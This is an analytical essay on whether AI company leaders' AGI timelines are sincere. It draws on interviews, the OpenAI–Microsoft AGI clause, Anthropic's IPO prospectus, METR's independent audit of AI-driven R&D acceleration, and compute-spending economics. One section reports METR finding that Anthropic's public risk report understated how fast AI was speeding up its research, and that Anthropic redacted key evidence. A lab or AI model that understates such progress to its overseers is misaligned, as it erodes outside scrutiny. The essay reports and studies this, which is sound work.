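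Recruiting gives company leaders the same incentive as courting investors, because ambitious researchers want to work where the breakthrough happens. Ma (2025), in *Sam Altman says the AI talent war is a bet*, reports that Altman told CNBC the talent market was the most intense of his career, and that companies were betting a "medium-sized handful of people" would make the discoveries that lead to superintelligence. In the same month, he told CNBC that AGI was not a very useful term. Researchers choosing an employer would have heard that the greatest discoveries were still to come, and customers disappointed by GPT-5 would have heard that AGI was the wrong thing to ask about.

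Regulation can give leaders a reason to exaggerate or to play down how close powerful AI is. A leader who says it is close may invite restrictions, but he may also gain influence over the rules because he seems to take the danger seriously. The 2024 essay *What's Going on With OpenAI's Messaging?* sorts OpenAI's claims by the people they would please. According to the essay, the claim that OpenAI will probably build transformative AI helps with hiring, while the claim that it is making nothing dangerous helps with governments and the public. One reader objected that they had never seen OpenAI make the second claim. The objection is fair, since Altman told the US Senate in May 2023 that AGI could be dangerous.

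Customers want a product that works now. They may pay more for one that seems close to AGI, but they will be angry if they expect AGI and get a chatbot. That would explain why Altman tried to calm OpenAI's admirers two weeks after writing on his blog that the company knew how to build AGI. As Fortune reported, the writer Gwern Branwen had speculated that OpenAI had found a way for its models to speed up their own development. On 20 January 2025, Altman complained on X that "twitter hype is out of control again". The Decoder (2025) reports that he said OpenAI had not built AGI and would not release it the next month, and told followers to cut their expectations "100x". The two messages are consistent, since OpenAI could know how to build AGI without having built it, but the first raises readers' expectations and the second lowers them.

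Public worry about jobs or loss of control gives company leaders a reason to say that AGI is not coming soon, or that it is coming soon but will change little. Altman gave the second answer at the New York Times DealBook Summit in December 2024, when he said that AGI could be built and "the world mostly goes on in mostly the same way" (quoted by Belsunces Gonçalves). In an essay the following February, he wrote that AGI's effect on scientific progress "may surpass everything else". Both statements could be true if discoveries sped up while daily life hardly changed, but a nervous reader would have much preferred the first and an investor the second.

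These pairs fit the idea that leaders change their message to suit the venue, but they are weak evidence for it, because anyone searching hundreds of interviews for opposite statements will find some. The blog and X were also both public, so Altman could not have kept their readers apart. A fair test would sort all of a leader's statements by audience before looking at the predictions in them.

### The case that AGI talk is hype

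Critics of the AI companies think the bias is large enough to make the forecasts worthless. Barfield (2025) reported in *Startups and academics clash* that many researchers regarded the leaders' claims as "marketing spin". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, testified beside Altman at the 2023 Senate hearing and told senators that AGI was not that close, "despite all of the media hype".

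In a passage reproduced in *AI Hype machine*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write that industry leaders have a poor record of predicting AI, and give Ilya Sutskever as an example. At OpenAI, which needed money for ever larger models, he had a reason to say that larger models would keep improving. After founding Safe Superintelligence, which has far less money than its competitors, he began to say that the supply of training data was running out. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that he may have changed his message because he now had to convince investors that a small company could compete.

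This is a good example because the speaker stayed the same while his interests changed. But the evidence about training data changed over the same period, and his views may also have influenced his interests. A researcher who had come to doubt that size was enough would have had good reason to start a smaller company with a different approach.

Belsunces Gonçalves makes the most ambitious version of the case. He describes AGI as "deep hype", a promise to transform civilisation at a date so uncertain that nobody can check it, so it keeps attracting money for years. Ordinary hype surrounds a product that will soon appear, and fades if the product disappoints. He argues that leaders present AGI as close enough to justify urgent investment and light regulation, but distant enough that nobody can hold them to a date. In his view, their timelines often shift with funding cycles and competition.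 He calls AGI a "sociotechnical fiction", an imagined thing that people treat as fact because scientists and engineers describe it, and that helps attract the money to build it, but he doesn't accuse the leaders simply of lying.

Altman's forecast in September 2024 that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away fits this account well. Three thousand days is about eight years, and nine thousand is almost 25. Crawford and Sobel would also expect such a forecast from a moderately biased speaker who still wants to convey something, so we can't tell from its vagueness whether he was hiding his view or giving as much of it as listeners could believe. Altman's date of December 2026 and Musk's of 2027 at the latest fit badly, because they are close enough to check and anyone trying to avoid a deadline would have chosen later ones.

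The evidence that timelines follow funding is also thin. Belsunces Gonçalves lists forecasts from 2011 to 2025 by four people, some about AGI and some about superintelligence, but does not compare their dates with when each company was raising money. Another of his premises, that AGI is not technically feasible, is much harder to defend now that AI systems are solving famous open problems in mathematics.

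Critics who point to a leader's incentives give a listener reason to disregard his claim that AGI is near, but not reason to think the claim is less likely to be true. If a leader who doubted that AGI was near would say "soon" exactly as often as one who believed it, hearing "soon" should not change the listener's estimate. To lower that estimate, she would need evidence that the leader privately disagrees with what he says, or that AGI is in fact far off.

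### What the replies establish

Defenders of the leaders point out that some of them held these views before they had much to sell. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, estimated in 2011 a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. DeepMind was about a year old and already needed investors, so he had some stake in the forecast. But Belsunces Gonçalves himself says AGI entered the investment mainstream in 2018, when OpenAI published its charter, and a short timeline was a much less obvious way to attract investors in 2011.

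Altman wrote in a blog post in early 2015, months before he helped to found OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. The post is good evidence that he took the idea seriously, but not of when he expected it to happen. It is stronger evidence than his statement to the technology analyst Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, that he had believed in the value of building AGI all along. He could describe his past beliefs however he liked in the interview, but he couldn't change a dated post that other people had read.

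The early statements make it unlikely that the founders invented their interest in AGI to raise money. But they don't show that any particular date given today is sincere, because a person can believe for decades that AGI is coming and still give investors an earlier date than they expect.

In 2024, OpenAI's Noam Brown, who works on models that reason at length before they answer, said on a podcast from the investment firm Redpoint that Altman's claim that "we basically know" what to do to build AGI matched the median view of the company's researchers, according to TubeGraph's summary. Brown himself had been more sceptical. He had expected that getting models to benefit from longer thinking would take at least ten years, but researchers largely solved the problem in two or three. If he described his colleagues correctly, Altman was saying what the people building the models thought.

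Brown also works for OpenAI, and a venture capital firm's podcast is no more neutral than a blog. But his account is more credible because hundreds of colleagues could have contradicted him, and because in January 2025, when OpenAI's admirers were most excited, he publicly complained of "vague AI hype" and said that plenty of research problems remained. His account makes it more likely that Altman was sincere, but it is weaker evidence that Altman was right, since people who expect AGI soon are more likely to join a company trying to build it.

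Another reply is that some executives with plenty of AI to sell have played AGI down. Microsoft's CEO, Satya Nadella, told WIRED in June 2023 that he was not at all worried about AGI "showing up, or showing up fast". Microsoft had announced a $10 billion partnership with OpenAI five months earlier, so if executives simply hyped what they sell, he should have said the opposite. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, said in 2018 that fear of an all-powerful AI was overhyped, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta dismissed similar fears in 2016.

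These examples disprove the claim that anybody who sells AI gains by saying AGI is near. They don't show that the companies that do say so have no incentive to exaggerate, because those companies have different interests. Microsoft and Amazon had large profitable businesses that regulation could damage, and Microsoft's contract with OpenAI gave it another reason to prefer that AGI be far off. A start-up raising money to build AGI has no such business to protect. Bezos and Zuckerberg were also discussing whether AI is dangerous, and someone can expect AGI soon without fearing it.

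Even if the replies showed that every leader was sincere, a listener would still have reason to doubt their judgement. Under the invented figures used earlier, a leader's word that AGI is near raises her estimate from 50% to 52%. Knowing for certain that he believes it would raise her estimate to 64%, and better evidence of his honesty couldn't raise it further.

Some defenders answer with evidence about the technology itself. Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* replied to critics such as Marcus by pointing to ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users at the time. That is good evidence that AI is useful, but a product can be useful without being anywhere near AGI. Performance on a specific job is more relevant. In October 2025, Altman said he believed OpenAI would have an automated research intern by September 2026. The Information's *Nvidia’s New Hedge Against Chip Competitors?*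 reported that Brown told a conference in July 2026 that he would already choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human intern for most research tasks, a claim that also advertised the model.

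## Statements that can be punished or checked

Leaders face little penalty for giving a wrong or insincere answer about AGI in an interview. But their companies sometimes have to make similar claims where a false one could cost them money, or where an outsider can check it against internal data. If leaders privately believe much less than they tell interviewers, the claims should be weaker in those settings.

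### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For almost seven years, a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft had financial terms that depended on whether OpenAI had achieved AGI. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, whose commercial rights would end once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause through the companies' later announcements. OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI early because its largest investor would lose commercial rights to its most valuable technology, which gave Microsoft good reason to want a demanding definition.

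A judge would have struggled to apply the charter's phrase "most economically valuable work". In 2023 the companies agreed on a financial test, which The Information reported in December 2024. As Willison recounts, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits that its earliest investors could claim, about $100 billion. This measured commercial success more than intelligence. A system as capable as a Nobel laureate might have failed if competition had kept its price low, and a less capable one might have passed by selling well.

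In October 2025 the companies changed the procedure so that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or the end of 2030, whichever came first. Its exclusive right to sell access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service also lasted until AGI. Microsoft's licence for the models and products now ran to 2032 whether or not OpenAI declared AGI, so it would have lost less from a declaration than before, but still a lot.

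Altman made two of his boldest remarks while this arrangement was in force: that AGI had gone "whooshing by", and that OpenAI had "basically" built it. OpenAI did not formally declare AGI after either remark. On 27 February 2026, the same month as the second remark, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that the contract's definition of AGI and the process for verifying it had not changed. Altman could have won back valuable rights by convincing the panel, so the fact that he didn't try suggests that he meant something looser than the contract did. This is only moderate evidence, because Microsoft was also a major shareholder and supplier of computing power, and OpenAI might have avoided a fight with it even over a claim it expected to win.

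The companies dropped the clause on 27 April 2026. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison reads as the end of the clause. Altman had retracted his claim within days, while the term "AGI" still had legal force. Five months after the term lost that force, Brockman announced the AGI era at a product launch. We would expect this difference if the contract had been restraining them, but OpenAI's models also improved a great deal between the two statements.

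The clause's removal doesn't show that the companies thought AGI was very near, or that they had given up on it, because they could have agreed on a price for removing the clause in either case. Suppose a verified declaration before 2031 would have moved $20 billion in value from Microsoft to OpenAI. If both companies put the chance of that at 10%, the clause was worth $2 billion to OpenAI and cost Microsoft the same, so $2 billion would have been a fair price for removing it. If both put the chance at 80%, the fair price would have been $16 billion.

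The companies changed several other terms on the same day. Microsoft's licence became non-exclusive, Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue, and OpenAI's total payments to Microsoft were capped. Outsiders can't tell how much of this was payment for the clause, so they can't infer from the price what the companies believed.

The clause's removal is slight evidence that OpenAI was not far more confident than Microsoft of getting a panel to verify AGI by 2030. If OpenAI had put the chance of verification at 80% and Microsoft at 10%, OpenAI would have wanted $16 billion to give up a clause that Microsoft would pay only $2 billion to remove. The clause would probably have survived, unless both sides badly wanted to avoid a lawsuit.

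### Emails and testimony from Musk's lawsuit

When Musk first sued OpenAI in February 2024, he asked the court to rule that GPT-4 was AGI and therefore fell outside Microsoft's licence. He withdrew the suit that June and brought a wider one in federal court in August, accusing OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its non-profit mission. Musk's court filings and OpenAI's replies have made many of the founders' early emails public.

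The most useful statement for timelines is an email that Sutskever sent Musk and Brockman in the summer of 2017, under the subject line "The business of building AGI". He wrote that in as little as four years, each overnight experiment would use so much computing power that, with the right algorithm, there would be "an actual chance of waking up to AGI". He expected researchers to need another two to four years of experiments to find that algorithm. On his fastest schedule, AGI would arrive between 2023 and 2025.

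OpenAI wrote in its charter the following April that the timeline to AGI "remains uncertain". So at least one founder was giving earlier dates in private than the company gave in public. If the founders had invented short timelines for an audience, critics would expect the opposite. But Musk was then OpenAI's main donor, and Sutskever was explaining to him why progress depended on better hardware, so the private email may also have been a sales pitch.

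Lying under oath has a clearer penalty, since a witness can go to prison for it. In a deposition for the case in October 2025, Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo to OpenAI's board in 2023 accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He also acknowledged that he had relied heavily on what Murati had told him. The accusation is some reason to be careful with Altman's statements in general, but it concerned how he dealt with his executives, not what he believed about AGI. The lawsuit is about promises and control, so lawyers on both sides have had little reason to ask witnesses for their AGI timelines or look for documents about them.

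### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for permission to sell its shares to the public for the first time. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) includes a prospectus, the document investors are supposed to use to decide whether to buy. Anthropic has far more reason to be accurate in the prospectus than Amodei has in a podcast.

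Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in an offering can sue if the registration statement contains a false statement about something important, or is misleading because it omits a fact. The company can be liable even for an innocent mistake, but its directors and the banks selling the shares can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with reasonable care.

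The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 protects a listed company's forecast if the company labels it as a forecast and adds meaningful warnings, or if investors can't prove that the company knew it was false. The protection doesn't cover initial public offerings. Investors can compare a listed company's forecasts with years of published results, but in an initial offering they have little to go on besides the prospectus.

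A failed forecast isn't necessarily a false statement. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that a company that writes "we believe" can be liable if it doesn't hold the belief, or if it makes the statement misleading by leaving out facts about the basis for the belief. The law therefore gives companies a reason to be sincere in their forecasts, even though nobody can yet show whether those forecasts are right.

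Anthropic's prospectus supports much of what Amodei says in interviews about how AI will advance. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from a close reading that the business plan centers on "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its competitors if it fails to do this. At Davos, Amodei traced his disagreement with Hassabis to the speed of this process. In *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its models write a growing share of its code and increasingly carry out its research. Turner (2026), in *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology*, quotes the company's belief that AI will "profoundly accelerate" progress in medicine and potentially cure cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

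Amodei has been much more willing to give numbers in interviews. For example, he gave Patel even odds on powerful AI by early 2028 or early 2029. In May his co-founder Jack Clark told Axios there was a more than 60% chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028. But Anthropic gives no date in its disclosure about AI speeding up research. Its lawyers would probably have removed one whether or not Amodei believed it, because a missed date is easy to use in court. So the lack of a date is hardly evidence that he has private doubts.

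Lawyers also have a reason to overstate dangers. A company can defend itself against a lawsuit by showing that it warned investors, and adding a warning has almost no downside. Nolan counts about 94 pages of risks in the prospectus, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and Amodei's reputation. She calls the list perhaps the wildest any company has published before going public. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays the danger down and tries to sound as much like a normal company as possible. They can both be right, because the warnings are extraordinary for a prospectus but mild for Amodei, who has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

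Anthropic's investors depend heavily on a few people. Its seven co-founders will together control a share carrying 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. Mowshowitz writes that if enough of them left, control would pass to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. A founder's departure could therefore matter a great deal to investors without being evidence about AGI. Technology companies routinely warn that they depend on key staff, so such a warning isn't evidence of a breakthrough that only a few people understand.

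Securities law also restricts what executives may say before and during a share offering, because regulators could treat remarks outside the prospectus as an unofficial attempt to sell shares. When Google went public in 2004, it had to add its founders' Playboy interview to its prospectus. On 1 June 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced in a few sentences that it had confidentially submitted a draft filing, and cited the SEC rule that limits such notices.

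A leader who becomes vaguer at such a time may be following legal advice. But the rules did not stop Anthropic from discussing self-improving AI. Three days after that notice, Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro published a blog post warning that AI might soon be able to improve itself without meaningful human involvement. They wrote that Claude now produced more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, Fortune (2026) reported, and called for an industry-wide pause in AI development.

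### METR's check on Anthropic

METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that tests AI models, has checked some of Anthropic's claims against internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the work between 12 August and 29 October 2026. It interviewed about 15 employees and examined benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

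METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate was based partly on an index combining scores from many benchmarks, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. The result fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low and made its recent progress look faster than it was.

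METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Anthropic would then make two years' worth of progress at the old pace in one year, and AI would account for nearly ten of the extra twelve months. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

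These results allow a rough check on one of Amodei's figures. In February he estimated that coding models gave a speed-up of 15% to 20%, three or four times the figure six months earlier. If the speed-up had kept growing at that rate, it would have reached roughly 80% to 160% by November. METR's estimates imply that AI was speeding up progress by about 80%. Amodei does not seem to have exaggerated, though he may have been measuring something slightly different, and few trends continue so steadily.

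Outsiders would have had trouble seeing this change. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) that the released models alone could still fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. The scores of unreleased models make that explanation much less plausible. Leaders who see such scores have better evidence than their listeners about the pace of progress, but not about how much progress AGI requires.

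METR also found that Anthropic had understated the acceleration in public. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety rules it wrote for itself, sets a threshold at twice the normal pace of progress, provided that AI is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase. In a risk report published in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

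The public statement was literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2. But the difference is only about 11 days of progress a year at the old pace, far less than the uncertainty in the estimate, and a reader would naturally have imagined a wider gap. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

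The understatement counts against the view that AI companies always exaggerate. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and "about twice as fast" would have impressed many investors more than "not yet by a factor of 2". But it also had reasons to choose the lower figure, because crossing the threshold requires extra monitoring and security work under its own policy and may alarm regulators. Anthropic may also have been careless. METR (2026) had already found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of weaknesses in a staff survey.

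Anthropic's position on the threshold changed quickly that autumn, as its own documents show.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Public risk report | AI is speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| August | Private version of the report | "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" |
| 26 October | Prospectus | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
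| 2 November | First amendment | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, and has missed an acceleration in the past |
| 9 November | Safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model does not meet the threshold, though the assessment is uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment | It has met the threshold, on the basis of expected progress |

*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the "may imminently meet" warning was new in the first amendment. Such revisions are more informative than the number of warnings, because lawyers copy standard warnings from one version to the next but have to decide to change one. By 10 November Anthropic had also deleted a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. METR published its findings on 5 November, between the two amendments, and may have influenced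 the second. Section 11 is another possible influence, because courts apply it to the text as it stands when the registration takes effect, which gives a company reason to correct its drafts before then.

Anthropic said it had based the determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The policy allows this because it covers a doubling that the company either observes or expects. The rule makes sense because benchmark scores reflect research the company has already done. By the time they show that progress has doubled, the faster research has been under way for months. The rule also explains how Anthropic could say on 9 November that its newest released model did not meet the threshold and on 10 November that the company did.

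A company's claim to have met a threshold is stronger evidence of what it believes than another warning about what might happen. Lawyers will add a warning about almost any conceivable danger, but they have little reason to let a company announce a determination it has not made. So Anthropic's leaders probably do expect AI to speed up AI research dramatically. But the threshold is far short of powerful AI, and a company could meet it years before building a system that can do everything on Amodei's list.

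Outsiders can't judge whether the expectation is reasonable. Zinner notes that Anthropic does not say which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. METR saw some of Anthropic's forecasts for future models, but Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including those forecasts, and said this was because the confidential details could help its competitors move faster. METR negotiated the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, so readers know that its main conclusions rest largely on evidence they can't see.

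## Why a company may expect AGI soon and still spend cautiously

People who distrust what AI leaders say often judge them by what they do instead. A contract for data centres can cost tens of billions of dollars, and the company may have to pay even if its leader's forecast is wrong. Economists call an action a costly signal of a belief if people without that belief would be less willing to take it. This test seems to count against Amodei, who gives some of the earliest dates for powerful AI but is proud of how carefully Anthropic spends.

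### Patel's challenge

At the New York Times DealBook Summit in December 2025, Amodei suggested that some competitors were taking too much risk. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Says Some Tech Firms Too Risky With AI Spending* (2025) quotes him on the "real dilemma" of paying for data centres years before anyone knows how fast AI's economic value will grow. Two months later he told Patel there was an even chance of a country of geniuses within one to three years, and Patel asked why he wasn't buying far more compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. Patel thought such caution made sense for someone with moderate timelines, but he argued that an AI that could do everything a Nobel laureate can would be worth trillions of dollars, so a company that expected one should want the biggest data centre it could get.

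Amodei answered that Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and stood at an annual rate of roughly $10 billion at the start of 2026. Two more years at that pace would bring it to $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Because data centres take a year or two to build, Anthropic had to decide in early 2026 how much compute it would have at the end of 2027. If it ordered $1 trillion of compute a year for five years, it would owe $5 trillion. If revenue reached only $800 billion, he said, "there's no hedge on earth that could stop me from going bankrupt". He expected the same result if revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, or if the growth came a year late.

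The $800 billion example overstates the danger because it assumes that a company spends all its expected revenue on compute. Later in the interview, Amodei sketched a more typical AI company that pays $100 billion a year for compute, uses half to serve customers and half to train new models, and takes in $150 billion. At that ratio, a company expecting $1 trillion in revenue would buy about $667 billion of compute, and could still pay for it if revenue came to $800 billion. The larger misses would still ruin the company, because revenue would reach only $250 billion by the end of 2027 if it grew fivefold, and only $100 billion if tenfold growth came a year late.

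Amodei said he was less sure how soon customers would adopt powerful AI than how soon it would arrive. He thought trillions in revenue might follow one or two years after its arrival, or possibly as many as five. A company could therefore predict to the month when powerful AI would arrive and still go bankrupt waiting for other businesses to use it.

Patel replied that if banks and drug companies were slow to hire the geniuses, the geniuses could start their own companies or work on improving AI. Amodei doubted that $1 trillion a year of compute would achieve much more than $300 billion, because each extra dollar spent on training improves a model less than the previous dollar did. Patel thought the returns on a genius might stay high even as they diminished, and that it would matter a great deal if a competitor was buying $1 trillion of compute. Amodei's case is weakest here because he expects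 AI systems to speed up AI research. If they are about to do so, spare compute is valuable for that research even when no customer wants it.

His argument about supply was stronger. Nobody could buy $10 trillion of compute for mid-2027, because manufacturers can't produce that much. He estimated that the industry was building 10 to 15 gigawatts of capacity in 2026 and tripling that amount each year, reaching about 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt per year, that comes to $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year. So the industry as a whole, though no single company, is on course to spend roughly what Patel thought someone who expects AGI soon should want to spend.

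Patel's last objection was that Amodei's position would also suit someone who thought AI was ten years from generating trillions of dollars of value. This differs slightly from expecting AGI in ten years, but Patel added that the caution made sense to him because a country of geniuses seemed hard to build and a long way off. "That's just not my view," Amodei said, and he predicted trillions in revenue before 2030. In his slowest plausible case, powerful AI arrives in 2028, when revenue is in the low hundreds of billions, and takes two more years to bring in trillions. This clarified what Amodei believed, but Patel had been asking whether Anthropic's behaviour supported such statements.

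### How much to buy when demand is uncertain

Operations researchers study a simple version of Amodei's dilemma called the newsvendor problem. A newspaper seller has to order the day's papers before knowing how many he can sell. He loses sales if he orders too few and is left with worthless papers if he orders too many.

Suppose a company is deciding whether to buy one more unit of compute. Let P be the chance that demand falls short, leaving the unit idle. The company should keep buying until the expected loss from an idle unit equals the expected gain from a useful one:

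P × cost of buying too much = (1 − P) × cost of buying too little

P = cost of buying too little / (cost of buying too little + cost of buying too much)

If buying too much is four times as harmful as buying too little, P is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. The company should buy enough to meet the 20th percentile of demand, the level it thinks demand has a 20% chance of falling below. A leader who was 80% sure that customers would need another data centre would expect to do equally well by ordering it or not ordering it.

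The invented figures below show what three companies might believe about demand for their compute in 2028. One expects AGI around 2028, another around 2035, and the third expects AI to sell poorly.

| Demand in 2028, per year | AGI around 2028 | AGI around 2035 | AI sells poorly |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 5% | 10% | 60% |
| $100 billion | 20% | 60% | 35% |
| $300 billion | 20% | 25% | 4% |
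| $1 trillion | 55% | 5% | 1% |
| **Median forecast** | $1 trillion | $100 billion | $20 billion |
| **Purchase at the 20th percentile** | $100 billion | $100 billion | $20 billion |

The two companies that expect AGI buy the same amount, although one has a median forecast ten times as high as the other's. From their orders alone, an outsider could distinguish them from the company that expects poor sales, but not from each other. If buying too much were only twice as harmful as buying too little, P would be a third, and the company with the early date would buy $300 billion while the one with the late date stayed at $100 billion. So an outsider could in principle use spending to tell early forecasts from late ones, but only if they knew how much each company stands to lose from buying too much or too little.

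Outsiders rarely know that, and the formula simplifies it by treating every idle unit as equally harmful. In practice, a company can survive a few idle buildings but go bankrupt with a few more. It may also be able to rent out spare compute or use it for research, which would make overbuying less harmful.

At the DealBook Summit, Amodei said that Anthropic wanted to be confident "even in the 10th percentile scenario", as Sources' *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning* quotes him. The fuller quotation in The Decoder shows he meant that Anthropic should be able to pay for its compute in such a scenario. This is a looser test than buying only as much compute as it could sell in that scenario, which in the newsvendor model would imply that overbuying was nine times as harmful as underbuying. The typical company in his interview with Patel could lose a third of its $150 billion in revenue and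 still pay its $100 billion compute bill, so it could safely buy more compute than it would sell in a bad year. That is why he said his margins basically determined how much buffer he had.

Patel also asked why Anthropic had told investors it would become profitable in 2028, when a company on the verge of powerful AI should be putting every dollar into more compute. Amodei answered that an AI company makes a profit when it underestimates demand and a loss when it overestimates it. A company that buys compute for the 20th percentile of forecast demand will underestimate demand about four times in five, so planning for a profit doesn't show that it expects AGI late.

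### What Anthropic has bought since

In December 2025, Amodei didn't know whether Anthropic's revenue would reach $20 billion or $50 billion in 2026. Demand turned out to be far above the bottom of that range. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) puts the company's revenue for the first half of 2026 at $16.28 billion. According to Mowshowitz, it took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter alone, 45% more than in the second. That is an annual rate of $67 billion, and another quarter of 45% growth would raise it to about $97 billion, very close to the tenfold growth that Amodei had been afraid to bet on.

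Anthropic's caution was expensive. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that the company spent $5.0 billion in one quarter on short-term compute, which it buys when demand exceeds its long-term capacity. Short-term compute costs more than long-term compute.

Anthropic has also signed much larger contracts. Its prospectus amendment of 10 November lists $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Despite the total, a chief executive who expected AGI in 2035 could reasonably have signed the same contracts. The sum due before the end of 2030 averages about $106 billion a year, which Anthropic's revenue would match if it rose a little more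 than half above its third-quarter rate and stayed there. Anthropic also had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz, so it could pay the first year's obligations with no revenue.

Someone who thought AI would sell poorly could not justify Anthropic's spending commitments. Anthropic owes much of the money no matter how little customers use its AI, while many of those customers can cut back or leave at short notice. Kahn reports that, as of June, Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion of contracted work still to deliver. It has started offering discounts to customers who commit to minimum spending over several years.

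Anthropic can end some of its compute contracts early. Willison (2026) quotes a SpaceX filing that describes Anthropic's agreement to pay $1.25 billion a month for compute until May 2029. Either company can end the agreement with 90 days' notice. Cape Fear Advisors count $213.8 billion of arrangements that Anthropic or a supplier may be able to end, or that depend on a supplier's financing, facilities or approvals. Other companies also carry part of the risk. Epoch AI describes roughly $35 billion of debt for buying Google's AI chips. The chipmaker Broadcom conditionally supports much of this financing in case Anthropic stops paying, and Google gives similar support for the loans behind some of the data centres. Each of these arrangements limits how much Anthropic loses if it buys too much compute, so by the newsvendor formula it should buy more even if nobody there has changed their mind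 about AGI.

The growth in Anthropic's spending commitments since February does not show that Amodei's timeline has shortened. The company's revenue has risen almost sevenfold since the start of the year, which is reason enough to increase its commitments.

### OpenAI's hedge and Google's deep pockets

OpenAI seems to have left itself room to adjust its spending, although its commitments are as large as Sam Altman's talk of AGI would suggest. In late 2025 it had $1.4 trillion of infrastructure commitments and yearly revenue of around $20 billion. When VKTR asked how OpenAI would pay for this, Altman said that its rapid growth put it on track, and that "there are checkpoints along the way" if its timing was a little wrong. The following month, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote about "structuring contracts with flexibility", in a passage reproduced in Briefly's *OpenAI's 2026 'focus'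 is 'practical adoption'*.

By February 2026, OpenAI was telling investors that it expected to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030, according to CNBC reporting cited by Futurism. Altman had spread the $1.4 trillion over about eight years, so the yearly average fell from $175 billion to perhaps $120 billion. That same month, he told Forbes that OpenAI had basically built AGI. Announced spending is also partly talk until a contract binds the company to it. The show notes for a July interview on the investing podcast Invest Like the Best mention a plan to build a gigawatt of new capacity every week. By Amodei's cost estimate, a year of building at that pace would add $520 billion to $780 billion to annual costs.

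In the interview, Altman described how OpenAI had hedged against slow revenue. *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, 龙's account on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reports that OpenAI's greatest worry in early 2025 was whether enough revenue would follow its enormous purchases of compute. It expanded into consumer apps and media partly so that it would have a use for the chips if revenue came slowly. Altman now finds the worry about revenue absurd and thinks OpenAI bought too little compute. In what seems to be a different interview that month, he said he had been "psyched out by the financial markets", according to *Sam Altman Admits OpenAI Undershot Compute* (Podcast Alpha, 2026).

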